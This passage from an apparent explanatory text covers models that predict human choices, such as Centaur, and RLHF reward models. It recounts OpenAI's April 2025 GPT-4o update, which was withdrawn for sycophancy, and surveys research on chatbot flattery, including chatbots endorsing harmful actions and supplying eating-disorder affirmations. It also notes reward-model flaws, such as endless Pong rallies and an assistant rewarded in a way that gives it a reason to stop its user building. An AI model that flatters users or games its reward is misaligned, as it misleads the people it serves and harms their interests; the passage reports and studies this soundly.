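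Baker and colleagues avoid this problem by holding the student's desires constant throughout a scenario, and GRAIL avoids it by assuming stable habits. Rawat and Rust point out that a model of someone who learns from experience has to track how rewarding she currently believes each option is, and update those beliefs after every choice. An observer with such a model could recognise Monday's lunch as an experiment. But the observer also has to make assumptions about how quickly she learns and how willing she is to try new things, since a cautious eater may settle on the first truck she finds tolerable and never discover the one she would have liked best.

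## How Centaur predicts human choices, and what its critics dispute

A system can also learn directly from records of people's choices, without using reward functions. The resulting human model gives the probability of each action but no reason for it. A prominent example is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They took Llama 3.1 70B, a language model Meta released openly, and trained it further on text versions of 160 psychology experiments.

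### From an experiment to text

The collection of experiments, Psych-101, contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 participants. They chose between gambles, learned which slot machine paid best, memorised items and sorted shapes into categories, among other tasks. Binz and colleagues wrote out each participant's session as a single document, with the instructions first and then every trial in order. *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (Liu and Ding, 2025), a critique of the model, reprints a trial from a gardening experiment. The text describes a tree's leaves and branches, names the garden, and then gives the key the participant pressed and the resulting points.

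A language model gives a probability to each possible next piece of text. During training, Binz and colleagues adjusted the model to make the participants' actual responses more probable. They ignored its errors on all other text, so training did not teach it to write instructions. They left Llama's original parameters unchanged and trained only a small set of added ones, equal to 0.15% of the original number.

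To predict a choice, Centaur receives the instructions, the current options, and everything the participant has chosen and been told so far. Much of the dispute is about which of these inputs it uses.

### Scoring a gamble

Suppose a woman can take £5 for certain or toss a coin for £12 or nothing. She gets this offer ten times and takes the £5 eight times. Model A always gives the £5 a probability of 0.8, and model B always gives it 0.6. If we count only correct guesses, both models score eight out of ten, because both rate the £5 as the more likely choice.

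Binz and colleagues instead used the negative log-likelihood, averaged over N choices, where lower is better:

score = −(1/N) Σ ln p(choice actually made)

Each time she takes the £5, model A's total rises by 0.22 and model B's by 0.51. Each time she tosses the coin, A's rises by 1.61 and B's by 0.92. The averages are 0.50 for A and 0.59 for B, so A is better, while a model that always gives each option a probability of 0.5 scores 0.69. The measure penalises overconfidence heavily. A model that gave the £5 a probability of 0.99 would score 0.93, worse than the 0.5 model, even though it would guess right eight times out of ten.

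### New participants and new tasks

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. They compared it with the original Llama and with 14 statistical and cognitive models from psychology, each suited to particular kinds of task. One such model, Rescorla–Wagner, describes learning from reward. It keeps a value V for each slot machine and updates it after a reward r:

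V ← V + α(r − V)

The learning rate α sets how far one result moves a machine's value. Suppose two machines start at a value of 0.5 and α is 0.5. If the left machine pays 1, its value rises to 0.75. The Boltzmann rule with β = 2.5 then gives a probability of 0.65 that the player chooses the left machine next. Unlike Centaur's parameters, α and β each have a meaning a psychologist can state.

The table shows the scores for new participants and for three kinds of experiment that were not in the training data. Scores in different rows aren't comparable, because the tasks have different numbers of possible answers.

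| Test | Centaur | Original Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| New cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Third option added to a two-option task | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than the cognitive models did in all but one experiment, by an average of 0.13. With a gap of that size, if a cognitive model gave the actual choice a probability of 0.50, Centaur would typically give it 0.57.

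The new cover story replaced spaceships looking for treasure with magic carpets but kept the underlying task. In the test with a third option, the cognitive model scored 0.98, a poor result close to the 1.10 or so expected from random guessing. It had been fitted to the two-option version. Binz and colleagues had kept logical reasoning out of Psych-101 altogether, and they found no suitable cognitive model for it. They also report that Centaur predicted behaviour well in six further kinds of experiment, including moral decisions and economic games.

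Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that the cognitive models were at a disadvantage. Psychologists usually fit such a model separately to each participant. Here each model used one set of parameters for everybody, while Centaur could adapt to a participant's earlier choices. Some of Centaur's lead may therefore come from learning individual habits within a session.

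### Removing the instructions

People tend to repeat or alternate their answers, so a model could predict them fairly well without using the task. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu (2025) report that Centaur beat the cognitive models even without the task. In other experiments, it did worse than the cognitive models when Xie and Zhu removed the participants' earlier choices.

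Liu and Ding tested Centaur on the four tasks where it had predicted people best, changing the text in three ways:

- They deleted the instructions but kept the description of each trial. Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks.
- They deleted everything except the choices. Centaur still won on two of the four.
- They replaced the instructions with an order always to output the letter J. Centaur mostly continued to predict what the participants had done, and again beat the cognitive models on all four.

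Critics conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical patterns and doesn't truly understand instructions. But its predictions were best with the full text in every task, so it made some use of the text that the other conditions left out.

The test with the letter J is less damaging than it looks. Centaur is meant to predict what a participant will do, and the text still showed the participant pressing other keys. A sensible human observer would also conclude that this person was ignoring the order. The test with only the choices is harder to dismiss, because Centaur had no information about the task, while the cognitive models did.

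Live Science asked the Centaur team about these findings for its article *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* but had received no reply by publication. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who took part in neither study, told the site that four tasks were too few to refute the wider research programme but enough to shift the burden of proof.

In August 2026, Oh and Gobet published a broader test in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*. They trained fourteen smaller language models on Psych-101, then masked different parts of the text in about thirty experiments. One condition kept the participant's choices and the sentence patterns but replaced the details of what the participant saw and the results of each choice with generic placeholders. The models lost 75.7% of what they had learned and did worse than chance, which indicates that they had not relied on the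 choices and sentence patterns alone.

These results can both be right. Past choices carry a lot of information in some tasks, and Liu and Ding picked the tasks where Centaur was strongest. They also measured success against cognitive models, which is an easier standard to meet if those models are poorly fitted. Across a wider range of tasks, Oh and Gobet's masking makes it unlikely that models of this kind predict from past choices alone. However, they masked the text for their own models, the largest of which had 14 billion parameters, compared with Centaur's 70 billion.

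Their results also suggest caution about new tasks. On experiments like those in the training data, a model with 0.6 billion parameters could match their reproduction of Centaur. On eighteen experiments outside Psych-101, only three of the fourteen models trained on Psych-101 beat the best language model without that training.

### Predicting the next choice and simulating a participant

Psychologists might also use Centaur to try out an experiment before recruiting anyone. It would then have to simulate a whole session, basing each choice on its own earlier ones rather than a person's.

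This is harder than predicting one choice at a time. Suppose the left of two slot machines pays more often for fifty rounds, and then the right one does. A participant plays left 55 times, then right 45 times. The rule "same as last time" predicts every choice after the first except the switch. But if the rule is used to generate the whole sequence of choices, it repeats the first choice in every round and never switches.

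Namazova and colleagues ran Centaur on a task of this kind 32 times. It switched only weakly on average, and in some runs it never switched, whereas people usually change within several rounds. The original Llama switched more clearly, even though Centaur predicted single choices better. The comparison data for this task came from a simulated Rescorla–Wagner learner, so the prediction scores are little evidence of how well either model predicts people. Centaur also made far more errors than people do on a card-sorting test that was not in its training data, and a specialised model did better than Centaur at both prediction and simulation.

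The two teams disagree about Centaur's behaviour on another task. Players receive some information about two slot machines and then have either one or six free choices. People explore more when they have six, because they can still use what they learn. When Binz and colleagues let Centaur play alone, it earned about as much as people did, 54.12 points on average against 52.78, and explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues found that its behaviour did not reflect the number of choices left. Binz and colleagues estimated exploration with a fitted parameter, while Namazova and colleagues tracked how often Centaur chose the better machine, which may explain part of the disagreement. Centaur could also earn about as much as people on average while making different decisions.

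### Prediction and explanation

Bowers and colleagues, in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, object that the model lacks basic human limits. According to Science (2025), critics pointed out that it could recall more digits than people can and respond with superhuman reaction times. Psych-101 includes memory experiments, so the digit result suggests that training on human choices did not give Centaur a general human memory limit. Binz and colleagues had reported that the uncertainty in Centaur's predictions helped to predict how long people took to answer, which can be true even if Centaur's own response times are not human.

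Bowers and colleagues add that even a model with human limits might not explain anything. Orr and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, likewise describe Centaur as a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition. They note that Centaur's developers first called it a unified model of human cognition but toned down the claim in the published version. That version says the next step is to turn Centaur into a theory.

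Binz and colleagues give one example of how that could work. Participants chose between two products, each rated good or bad by four experts of differing reliability. DeepSeek-R1, another language model, produced the hypothesis that people count the good ratings and use the most reliable expert's rating only to break ties. Binz and colleagues then looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and this rule did not. In these cases, people chose the product with fewer good ratings because a more reliable expert had rated it good.

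They therefore replaced the rule with a weighted mixture of two strategies. Counting gives every good rating a weight of 1, while the other strategy gives the four experts weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, from most to least reliable. Suppose only the most reliable expert likes product A, and the next two like product B. B wins by 2 to 1 under counting, and A wins by 1 to 0.75 under the other strategy. A wins under the mixture if the other strategy makes up more than 80% of it. The mixture, which can be written on one line, fitted people's choices about as well as Centaur did.

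This is a good use for a model that can't explain its own predictions. Oh and Gobet similarly suggest using such models to estimate how much of people's behaviour is predictable at all, so that theorists know how much is left to explain. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) finds that Centaur's simulated data could help discover theories about a variant of the product task, but recommends using human participants when an experiment is very different from the training data.

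### Predicting one person

A model can accurately predict how often a population makes each choice but still predict individuals' choices poorly. Suppose 60 people out of 100 take a sure £5 and 40 gamble. A model that assigns everyone a 0.6 probability of taking the £5 scores 0.67. If the same 60 people would take the £5 every time, a model that identified them could score close to 0. If each person decides afresh with a 0.6 probability of taking it, no model can improve on 0.67.

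Psych-101 doesn't link participants across experiments, so it can't be used to test whether a person's behaviour in one experiment helps to predict their behaviour in another. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) introduced a successor, Psych-201, which has 208,021 participants and adds details such as age and nationality.

*Cross-Centaur* (Asano, Suganuma and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of transfer directly. Each of 591 participants completed up to six tasks from two of four categories. The model used a participant's record from one task to predict their choices in another. The table gives the model's scores for participants it had not seen in training, on pairs of tasks from different categories.

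| Task to be predicted | Cross-Centaur | Centaur | Qwen3-14B, with no training on human choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning which option pays best | 0.787 | 0.828 | 0.883 |
| Weighing risks, amounts and delays | 0.720 | 0.802 | 0.735 |
| Inferring categories and quantities | 0.809 | 0.875 | 0.819 |
| Sharing and cooperating | 1.160 | 1.204 | 1.181 |

The original Centaur did worse than Qwen3-14B, an ordinary language model, in three of the four categories. Cross-Centaur did best in all four, but in those three the typical probability it gave to the participant's actual choice was only about 1 to 2% higher than Qwen3-14B's. Part of that gain could come from learning how people in general approach these tasks. But Asano and colleagues report that the gains depended on giving the model the right participant's record, so at least some of the information was specific to the individual. The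 sessions typically lasted 36 minutes, too short to show whether the same tendencies persist for months.

Other researchers, including Park and colleagues in 2024, have tried to simulate individuals by giving a language model a persona or the person's self-reports. Asano and colleagues warn that such descriptions can be incomplete and that the results can depend on the wording of the prompt. An accurate self-report can still leave out how someone behaves when money is at stake.

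### From choices to preferences

Suppose Centaur correctly gives a probability of 0.8 that a man will take £5 over the coin toss. He may dislike risk, believe the coin is biased, or press the same key out of habit. As with the student's path to the food truck, we can't tell from a good prediction which explanation is true.

Centaur's results on altered tasks matter more for this question than its results on new participants, because predictions that hold up when the situation changes are better evidence. But Centaur's output is still the probability of a choice. Suppose a man usually presses the key for £5 out of habit, though he would rather toss a coin. An assistant that copied his most likely key press would take the £5 for him.

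## What GPT-4o's April 2025 update showed about learning from ratings

Centaur learned from people's choices to predict them. Chatbot companies also collect people's choices, but use them to decide how the chatbot should behave. They ask people which of two replies is better, then train the chatbot to write more replies of the preferred kind, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that was trained partly on users' ratings. The company withdrew it within days because it flattered people.

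### From comparisons to a reward model

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to train software to do tasks that people can't easily demonstrate or define but can recognise when done well. One task was a backflip by Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The researchers compared pairs of clips of the robot moving, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, Hopper could repeatedly do a backflip and land upright.

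The comparisons trained a reward model, a network that predicts which output people will prefer. It gives each output a score r, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

This is the Boltzmann rule with two options and β = 1. Training a reward model is therefore another way to infer a reward function from behaviour, in this case a person's answer to a question.

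Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she plans to quit her job and sell candles. A frank reply points out that her rent is higher than her likely sales, while a flattering reply calls the plan brave. The reward model scores the frank reply 1.0 and the flattering reply 0.5, so the predicted probability that a rater will prefer the flattering reply is e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + e^1.0), or 0.38. A rater then prefers the flattering reply.

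The training program measures the error as −ln 0.38, or 0.97, the same negative log-likelihood used in the Centaur study. To reduce it, the program raises the score of the flattering reply and lowers the score of the frank one, each in proportion to 1 − 0.38 = 0.62. With a step size of 0.5, the scores become 0.81 for flattery and 0.69 for frankness, and the predicted probability rises from 0.38 to 0.53. A real program adjusts the network's parameters instead of the two scores, so the scores of similar replies change too. If 70% of raters prefer the flattering reply, the gap between the scores settles at ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85.

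The developers then train the chatbot's policy. The chatbot writes replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Christiano and colleagues found that people need to keep supplying comparisons during this stage. When they fitted the reward model only to early play in the video game Pong, the software sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which produced endless rallies.

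Training can also turn a slight preference among raters into a strong habit. If 55% of raters prefer the flattering reply, its score is only 0.20 higher, but a policy that maximises the score will flatter every time. Developers usually add a penalty for straying from the original model. With the standard penalty, training multiplies the original odds of flattery by e^(0.20/λ), where λ is the penalty's strength. If the odds start even and λ = 0.1, the trained chatbot flatters 88% of the time.

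### What OpenAI changed, and what its tests missed

OpenAI trained GPT-4o on several reward signals at once, including whether replies were correct, safe and liked by users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, along with changes intended to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

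This can happen without anyone deciding to reward flattery. Suppose the main signal gives the frank reply 0.8 and the flattering one 0.5, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.4 and 0.8. If the thumbs signal has half the weight of the main one, the frank reply scores higher, 1.0 to 0.9. If the weights are equal, the flattering reply scores higher, 1.3 to 1.2. OpenAI's account gives neither the real weights nor a test of the thumbs signal on its own, so we don't know how much of the problem that signal caused.

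| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 24–25 April | OpenAI released the update |
| 27 April | Late at night, it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery |
| 28 April | It began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours |
| 29 April | It published its first explanation |
| 2 May | It published a longer one |

OpenAI rolled back the update for free users first. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on 29 April that paying users would follow later that day.

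Some of the replies could have been harmful. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a case, reported by Bloomberg, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them.

In hands-on testing before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree too much. Some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, yet none of the tests required for release measured it. OpenAI released the update because the automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The company later described the decision as "the wrong call".

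The trial with users had the same weakness as the new training signal. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well in it. The testers' unease was more useful because it came from a different kind of judgement.

### What a rating leaves out

A rating records what someone thinks of a reply when they read it. The woman with the candles may enjoy the flattering reply and press thumbs-up, then find six months later that she can't pay her rent. Her rating can't reflect that outcome. Her approval is weak evidence of what she wants, as it is when the host says "perfect, thank you" for badly cut onions.

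Raters also can't judge qualities that are hidden from them. The standard reward functions for the simulated robots penalised large turning forces, but these forces don't show in a video clip, so Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty from their tasks. A chatbot's developers can't drop the requirement for accuracy in the same way, even though a false medical claim may look just as good to a rater as a true one.

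OpenAI said in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help when people later regret the advice. It will help less if flattery keeps them satisfied, because then they may never learn that the advice was bad.

### How often chatbots flatter, and what it does to people

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-4o, on requests for personal advice. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing only posts where the forum's users had judged the writer to be at fault. The models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average.

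They also gave the models 6,560 statements about harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature. Among replies that clearly endorsed or rejected the action, an average of 47% endorsed it. A typical model gave 1,432 such replies, so most of its replies took no clear position.

Cheng and colleagues tested the effects of flattery by having 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Half of them used a chatbot that endorsed their actions about as often as leading commercial models do, and the other half used one that did not. In two further experiments, a total of 1,605 people imagined themselves in a conflict and read a single reply. The table shows how the average ratings after flattering replies differed from those after frank ones.

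| Experiment | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying the chatbot's tone | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, varying the stated source | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real conflict, live chat | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Neither rating differed significantly between warm and machine-like replies, or when participants were told that the reply came from a person rather than an AI system. A warning that the advice comes from a machine is therefore unlikely to protect people.

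The live chat was the most realistic of the three experiments, and its effects were the smallest. Participants who talked to the sycophantic chatbot were less willing to make amends than those who talked to the frank one, by about half a point on a seven-point scale. The study measured what people said they would do, not whether they apologised. Some of the difference may come from the frank chatbot making people doubt themselves.

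Participants nevertheless rated the flattering chatbot's replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again, according to a preprint of the study (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). A company that replaced thumbs-up ratings with the number of returning users could therefore still reward flattery.

Other research finds that sycophancy affects what people believe about the world and themselves. *SWAY* (2026) reviews evidence that flattery makes people more confident without necessarily bringing them closer to the truth. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which people rated themselves as more intelligent and empathetic after talking to agreeable models.

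The measured rate of flattery depends heavily on the definition. One widely cited test of medical and mathematical questions found sycophancy in 58.2% of cases, but models changed a right answer to a wrong one in only 14.7%. Klem and Peters (2026) note in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* that this test ranked Gemini the most sycophantic of the models it compared, while a test of social flattery ranked it the least.

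Later models seem to praise people less openly. Klem and Peters cite a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who had a simulated user hold twenty-turn conversations with ChatGPT and graded the intensity of praise in each reply, up to a maximum of 3. GPT-4o averaged 1.66, and its successor, GPT-5, averaged 0.78.

A model can also flatter users without openly praising them. Klem and Peters tested ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 1,000 conflicts, each told once from each side. A model counted as sycophantic if it told both parties that they were not at fault. DeepSeek did this in 43% of conflicts through its public app and in 82.3% through its developer interface. The test may overstate sycophancy because it also counts consistent judgments that neither party was to blame.

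On most measures, though, the four models flattered users more in their apps than through the developer interface. Nearly all published tests use the developer interface, so they may underestimate how much flattery ordinary users see. All four companies have since released newer models, but there are few comparable results for them.

*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) cites research by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher in Nature, which found that training language models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. However, training a model to resist users may make it ignore them even when they are right. A good assistant should change its answer when a user provides new information, and *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) argues that sycophancy is closely connected to this ability.

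### What happens when raters disagree

Developers usually combine comparisons from many people and fit a single reward model to them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that this amounts to combining people's preferences with a voting rule called the Borda count.

An option's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to each option on the list, averaged over the list. Siththaranjan and colleagues include the option itself in this average, as a tie worth 0.5. They show that, with unlimited comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, the reward model ranks the options in the same order as their Borda counts.

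In an example from their proof, a chatbot can answer a question about a spreadsheet with a detailed program, a short tip or a link to the manual. The program is excellent for people who can code and worthless to everyone else. The table shows the value of each answer to three groups of users.

| Share of users | Program | Tip | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
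| Average value | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |

The program has the highest average value by far. It would also win a majority vote against either alternative, since 60% of people prefer it to the tip and 60% prefer it to the link. The tip loses to the program but beats the link with 90% of the vote. The Borda counts are:

- Program: (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.57
- Tip: (0.5 + 0.4 + 0.9) / 3 = 0.60
- Link: (0.5 + 0.4 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.33

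The reward model therefore ranks the tip first. No single set of scores can match all three votes. If we set the link's score to 0, the best-fitting scores are about 1.17 for the tip and 1.03 for the program. With these scores, the model predicts that 46% of people prefer the program to the tip, when the true figure is 60%.

The tip wins only because the link is on the list. Without the link, the program would beat the tip by 60% to 40%. So the chatbot's behaviour can depend on which poor answers the developers happened to include in the comparisons.

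Raters can also gain by lying. If the 60% who want the program claimed to prefer the link to the tip, the tip's count would fall to 0.40 and the link's would rise to 0.53, so the program would win with 0.57.

Combining raters isn't always harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the reward model ranks options by average value if people's disagreements are equally large and equally random for every option. This may be roughly true of two ways to phrase the same sentence, but not of an answer that matters a great deal to a few people. In the paper's example, most users of a chatbot that advises students on applying to college come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. These users outvote the students who can't afford college without the grant, even though their dislike is mild.

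More comparisons would not solve this, because a vote doesn't show how much the voter cares. Suppose half the users prefer an answer that mentions the grant and half prefer one that doesn't. Those in favour might gain 3 units of benefit from it while the others lose 1, or they might gain 1 while the others lose 3. The votes are the same in both cases, but mentioning the grant is better on average in the first and worse in the second.

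### Reward models that allow for disagreement

A distributional reward model gives each reply a range of scores instead of one number. In the simplest version, each reply has an average μ and a spread σ, and the probability that someone prefers A to B is

Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A wide spread signals that people disagree about a reply, or judge it by different standards.

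Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the idea on data in which some labels were based on helpfulness and others on avoiding harm, without telling the reward model which were which. They then gave it 187 pairs of replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into doing something harmful. One reply in each pair was safe and the other was harmful. The cautious version ranked each reply by a score near the bottom of its range, so a reply would rank low if some labels counted strongly against it.

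| Reward model | Preferred the harmful reply | Agreed with people about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, ranked by average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, ranked cautiously | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from the cautious ranking, since the distributional model did worse than the standard one when it used averages. The researchers created much of the disagreement by having another language model relabel half the data by the opposite standard, so it is harder to say how well the method would handle natural disagreement among people.

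A cautious ranking makes sense when one group considers a reply dangerous. But advice about the Pell Grant also divides people, so a cautious ranking would lower its score and leave the poorer students worse off. The spread in ratings shows that people disagree, but not whose view should count for more.

A personalised reward model addresses this by taking information about the user as a second input, such as a summary of their earlier comparisons, so it can score the same reply differently for each person. A student who has repeatedly preferred answers about fees and loans would then be more likely to hear about the grant, even if most other users find it irrelevant.

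Such a model has far less data about each person than a shared model has about everyone, and it can't settle questions that need one rule for all users, such as whether to explain how to make a weapon. It could also make flattery worse. If a man gives a thumbs-up whenever the chatbot agrees with him about his ex-wife, a model of his personal approval will learn to give higher scores to answers that take his side. OpenAI noticed that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes worsened the effects of sycophancy, although it had no evidence that this happened broadly.

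OpenAI's plans for personalisation rely more on users' explicit choices. The company said that no single default could suit 500 million weekly users and that it would let them choose among several personalities. Someone who chooses a blunt personality can later get frank advice, even if they would have given that advice a thumbs-down at the time.

### Whether preferences are the right target

Better reward models would still aim to give people what they prefer. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is the wrong aim. A preference ranks one outcome above another but leaves out the reasons. Two people may both prefer the frank reply about the candles, one because she values honesty and the other because she dislikes her friend's shop. These reasons matter when the situation changes. Some values may also not fit on a single scale, in which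 case a person torn between honesty and kindness has no underlying score that decides between them.

They propose that an AI system should instead follow standards that suit its role and that the people it affects could agree on. We already judge many professionals this way. A good piano teacher corrects a pupil's fingering even if the pupil would rate a lesson full of praise higher, because correcting mistakes is part of a teacher's job.

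The best reply is that these standards also have to come from what people want. A pupil who enjoys praise during the lesson may still want, on reflection, a teacher who corrects mistakes. If people would choose honest assistants after thinking it over, then honesty is one of their preferences, and thumbs-up data is flawed because it records the wrong preferences. People who disagree about the standards would also need a way to weigh their competing wishes, so the difficulties of voting would arise again.

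I find this reply persuasive about where standards come from, but accepting it means giving up much of the case for learning from ratings. Somebody has to decide which preferences count as considered, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that nobody can do so from behaviour alone. The dispute is partly about words, because both sides can agree that a chatbot should sometimes give an answer that its user will rate poorly.

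When OpenAI released the April update, its Model Spec, a document describing how its models should behave, already explicitly discouraged sycophancy. The company had plenty of data on whether users were pleased, but no release test to check whether GPT-4o was following that guidance.

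## A Minecraft assistant that must infer what to build

An assistance game rewards an assistant for achieving what a person wants, which the assistant must infer. Training on ratings, by contrast, rewards a chatbot for pleasing the rater. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) used an assistance game to train an assistant to help people build houses in Minecraft, a video game in which players place and break blocks. The person sees a blueprint of the house, while the assistant sees only the blocks and what the person does with them.

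### A shared goal that only the human knows

An assistance game has these parts:

- a set of states S, which here covers the blocks in the world and the positions of the players
- a set of actions for the human, A^H, and another for the assistant, A^R
- a set Θ of possible reward parameters, where each θ describes one goal, such as the blueprint of one house
- a reward R(s, a^H, a^R; θ), which both players receive
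- probabilities for the starting state and goal, and for how actions change the state

The human follows a policy π_H(a^H | s, θ). The assistant follows a policy π_R(a^R | h), where h is everything that has happened so far. The assistant's policy doesn't include θ because the assistant can't see the goal. Both players try to maximise the same expected total,

J = E[Σ γ^(t−1) R(s_t, a_t^H, a_t^R; θ)]

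where γ is the discount factor. Fern and colleagues introduced games of this kind in 2014 as "hidden-goal MDPs", and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did so in 2016 as "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning".

Earlier experiments used about ten possible goals or fewer, such as collecting lemons or gemstones. The Minecraft game has more than 10^400 possible goals. Its world is a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 locations, each holding one of ten block types, including air. A correct placement or removal earns 1 point, and an incorrect one loses 1.

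An assistant that doesn't know what a person wants to build has a reason to watch them. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that a wall should be one block higher. Adding the block is worth nothing on average, so the assistant does better to dig the foundation, which requires little knowledge of the plan, and see what the person does with the wall.

The assistant also has a reason to accept correction. Suppose it has built a wall five blocks high and assigns a probability of 0.8 to that height being right and 0.2 to four blocks. The person then breaks a block off the top. Suppose someone who wanted four blocks would do this with probability 0.3, and someone who wanted five would do it by accident with probability 0.01. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the person wants a four-block wall rises to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.008), or 0.88. Removing another block from the top row is now worth 0.88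 − 0.12 = 0.76 points on average, so the assistant should take down the rest of the row. An assistant that was certain about the five-block wall would put the missing block back.

### Why ordinary reinforcement learning built almost nothing

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method that makes actions more likely when higher rewards follow them. PPO easily learned to build houses when it could see the blueprint, but without the blueprint its assistant contributed 0% of the house on average.

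The researchers attribute the failure to noise in the reward. Early in training, most of the assistant's blocks were wrong, so it learned most clearly that placing blocks loses points. Even a sensible guess could lose a point. The shared reward also rose and fell with the human's actions, which the assistant could influence only indirectly. As a result, the assistant learned to build little or nothing.

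Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, along with other adjustments, raised its contribution to 7%. But this reward gives the assistant an incentive to stop the human from building, so that it can place the blocks itself.

### Four predictions and a search

PPO had to learn what the person wanted and how to help from the same noisy signal. AssistanceZero learns the two separately. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered Go and chess partly by simulating possible sequences of moves. AlphaZero can simulate a game exactly because it knows the rules and how to score the result. The Minecraft assistant doesn't know what the human will do next or which blocks are correct, so it has to predict both. Its neural network reads the history and has four outputs, called heads:

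| Head | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Policy | Which assistant actions look promising |
| Value | How much reward is still to come |
| Reward parameters | The probability of each block type at each location in the finished house |
| Human action | The probability of each action the human might take next |

Before acting, the program runs a series of simulations, which build up a tree of possible futures. Each simulation has five steps:

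1. The program picks an assistant action, favouring those that the policy head rates highly, that have scored well in earlier simulations, or that it has rarely tried.
2. It draws a human action from the predicted probabilities.
3. It works out the resulting state and estimates the reward from the predicted house.
4. It repeats these steps until it reaches a situation it has not simulated before, where the value head estimates the remaining reward.
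5. It uses the total to update the score of every action along the way.

Suppose the network predicts that an empty location should end up as brick with probability 0.6, wood with probability 0.1 and air with probability 0.3. Placing brick there earns 1 if brick is right, 0 if the location needs wood and −1 if it should stay empty. The estimated reward is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, so the brick is worth placing unless another action has a higher estimated reward.

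During training, the program runs 100 simulations before each action and usually takes the action it tried most often in them. The network's policy head then learns to match the search's choices, and its value head learns to predict the rewards that followed. The other two heads learn to predict the true blueprint and the human's actions, both of which the training program can look up.

With the same simulated human, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house, compared with 7% for the best version of PPO. It did equally well when Laidlaw and colleagues turned off the search after training and used only the policy head, so the search was useful mainly for learning. A version without memory made no useful contribution.

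### Choosing a human to practise with

The assistant needs far more practice than people could provide, so it trains with a simulated human. If the simulated human behaves unlike real people, the assistant may learn habits that don't help them. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models.

Two of the models learned to build by maximising reward, one with PPO and the other with AlphaZero. The PPO model approximates Boltzmann rationality. Three more learned to imitate five people from recordings of 18 building sessions. In half of the sessions the person built alone, and in the other half an experienced player helped. One model learned from the solo sessions, one from the assisted sessions and one from both. The last three models each combined one of these imitation models with piKL, a planning method that looks for rewarding actions while staying close to what a person would do.

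The table shows the two reward-maximising models and the versions of the other models that learned from all 18 sessions. Prediction error is the average negative log-likelihood of people's moves when they built alone, so lower is better.

| Human model | Prediction error | House completed after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
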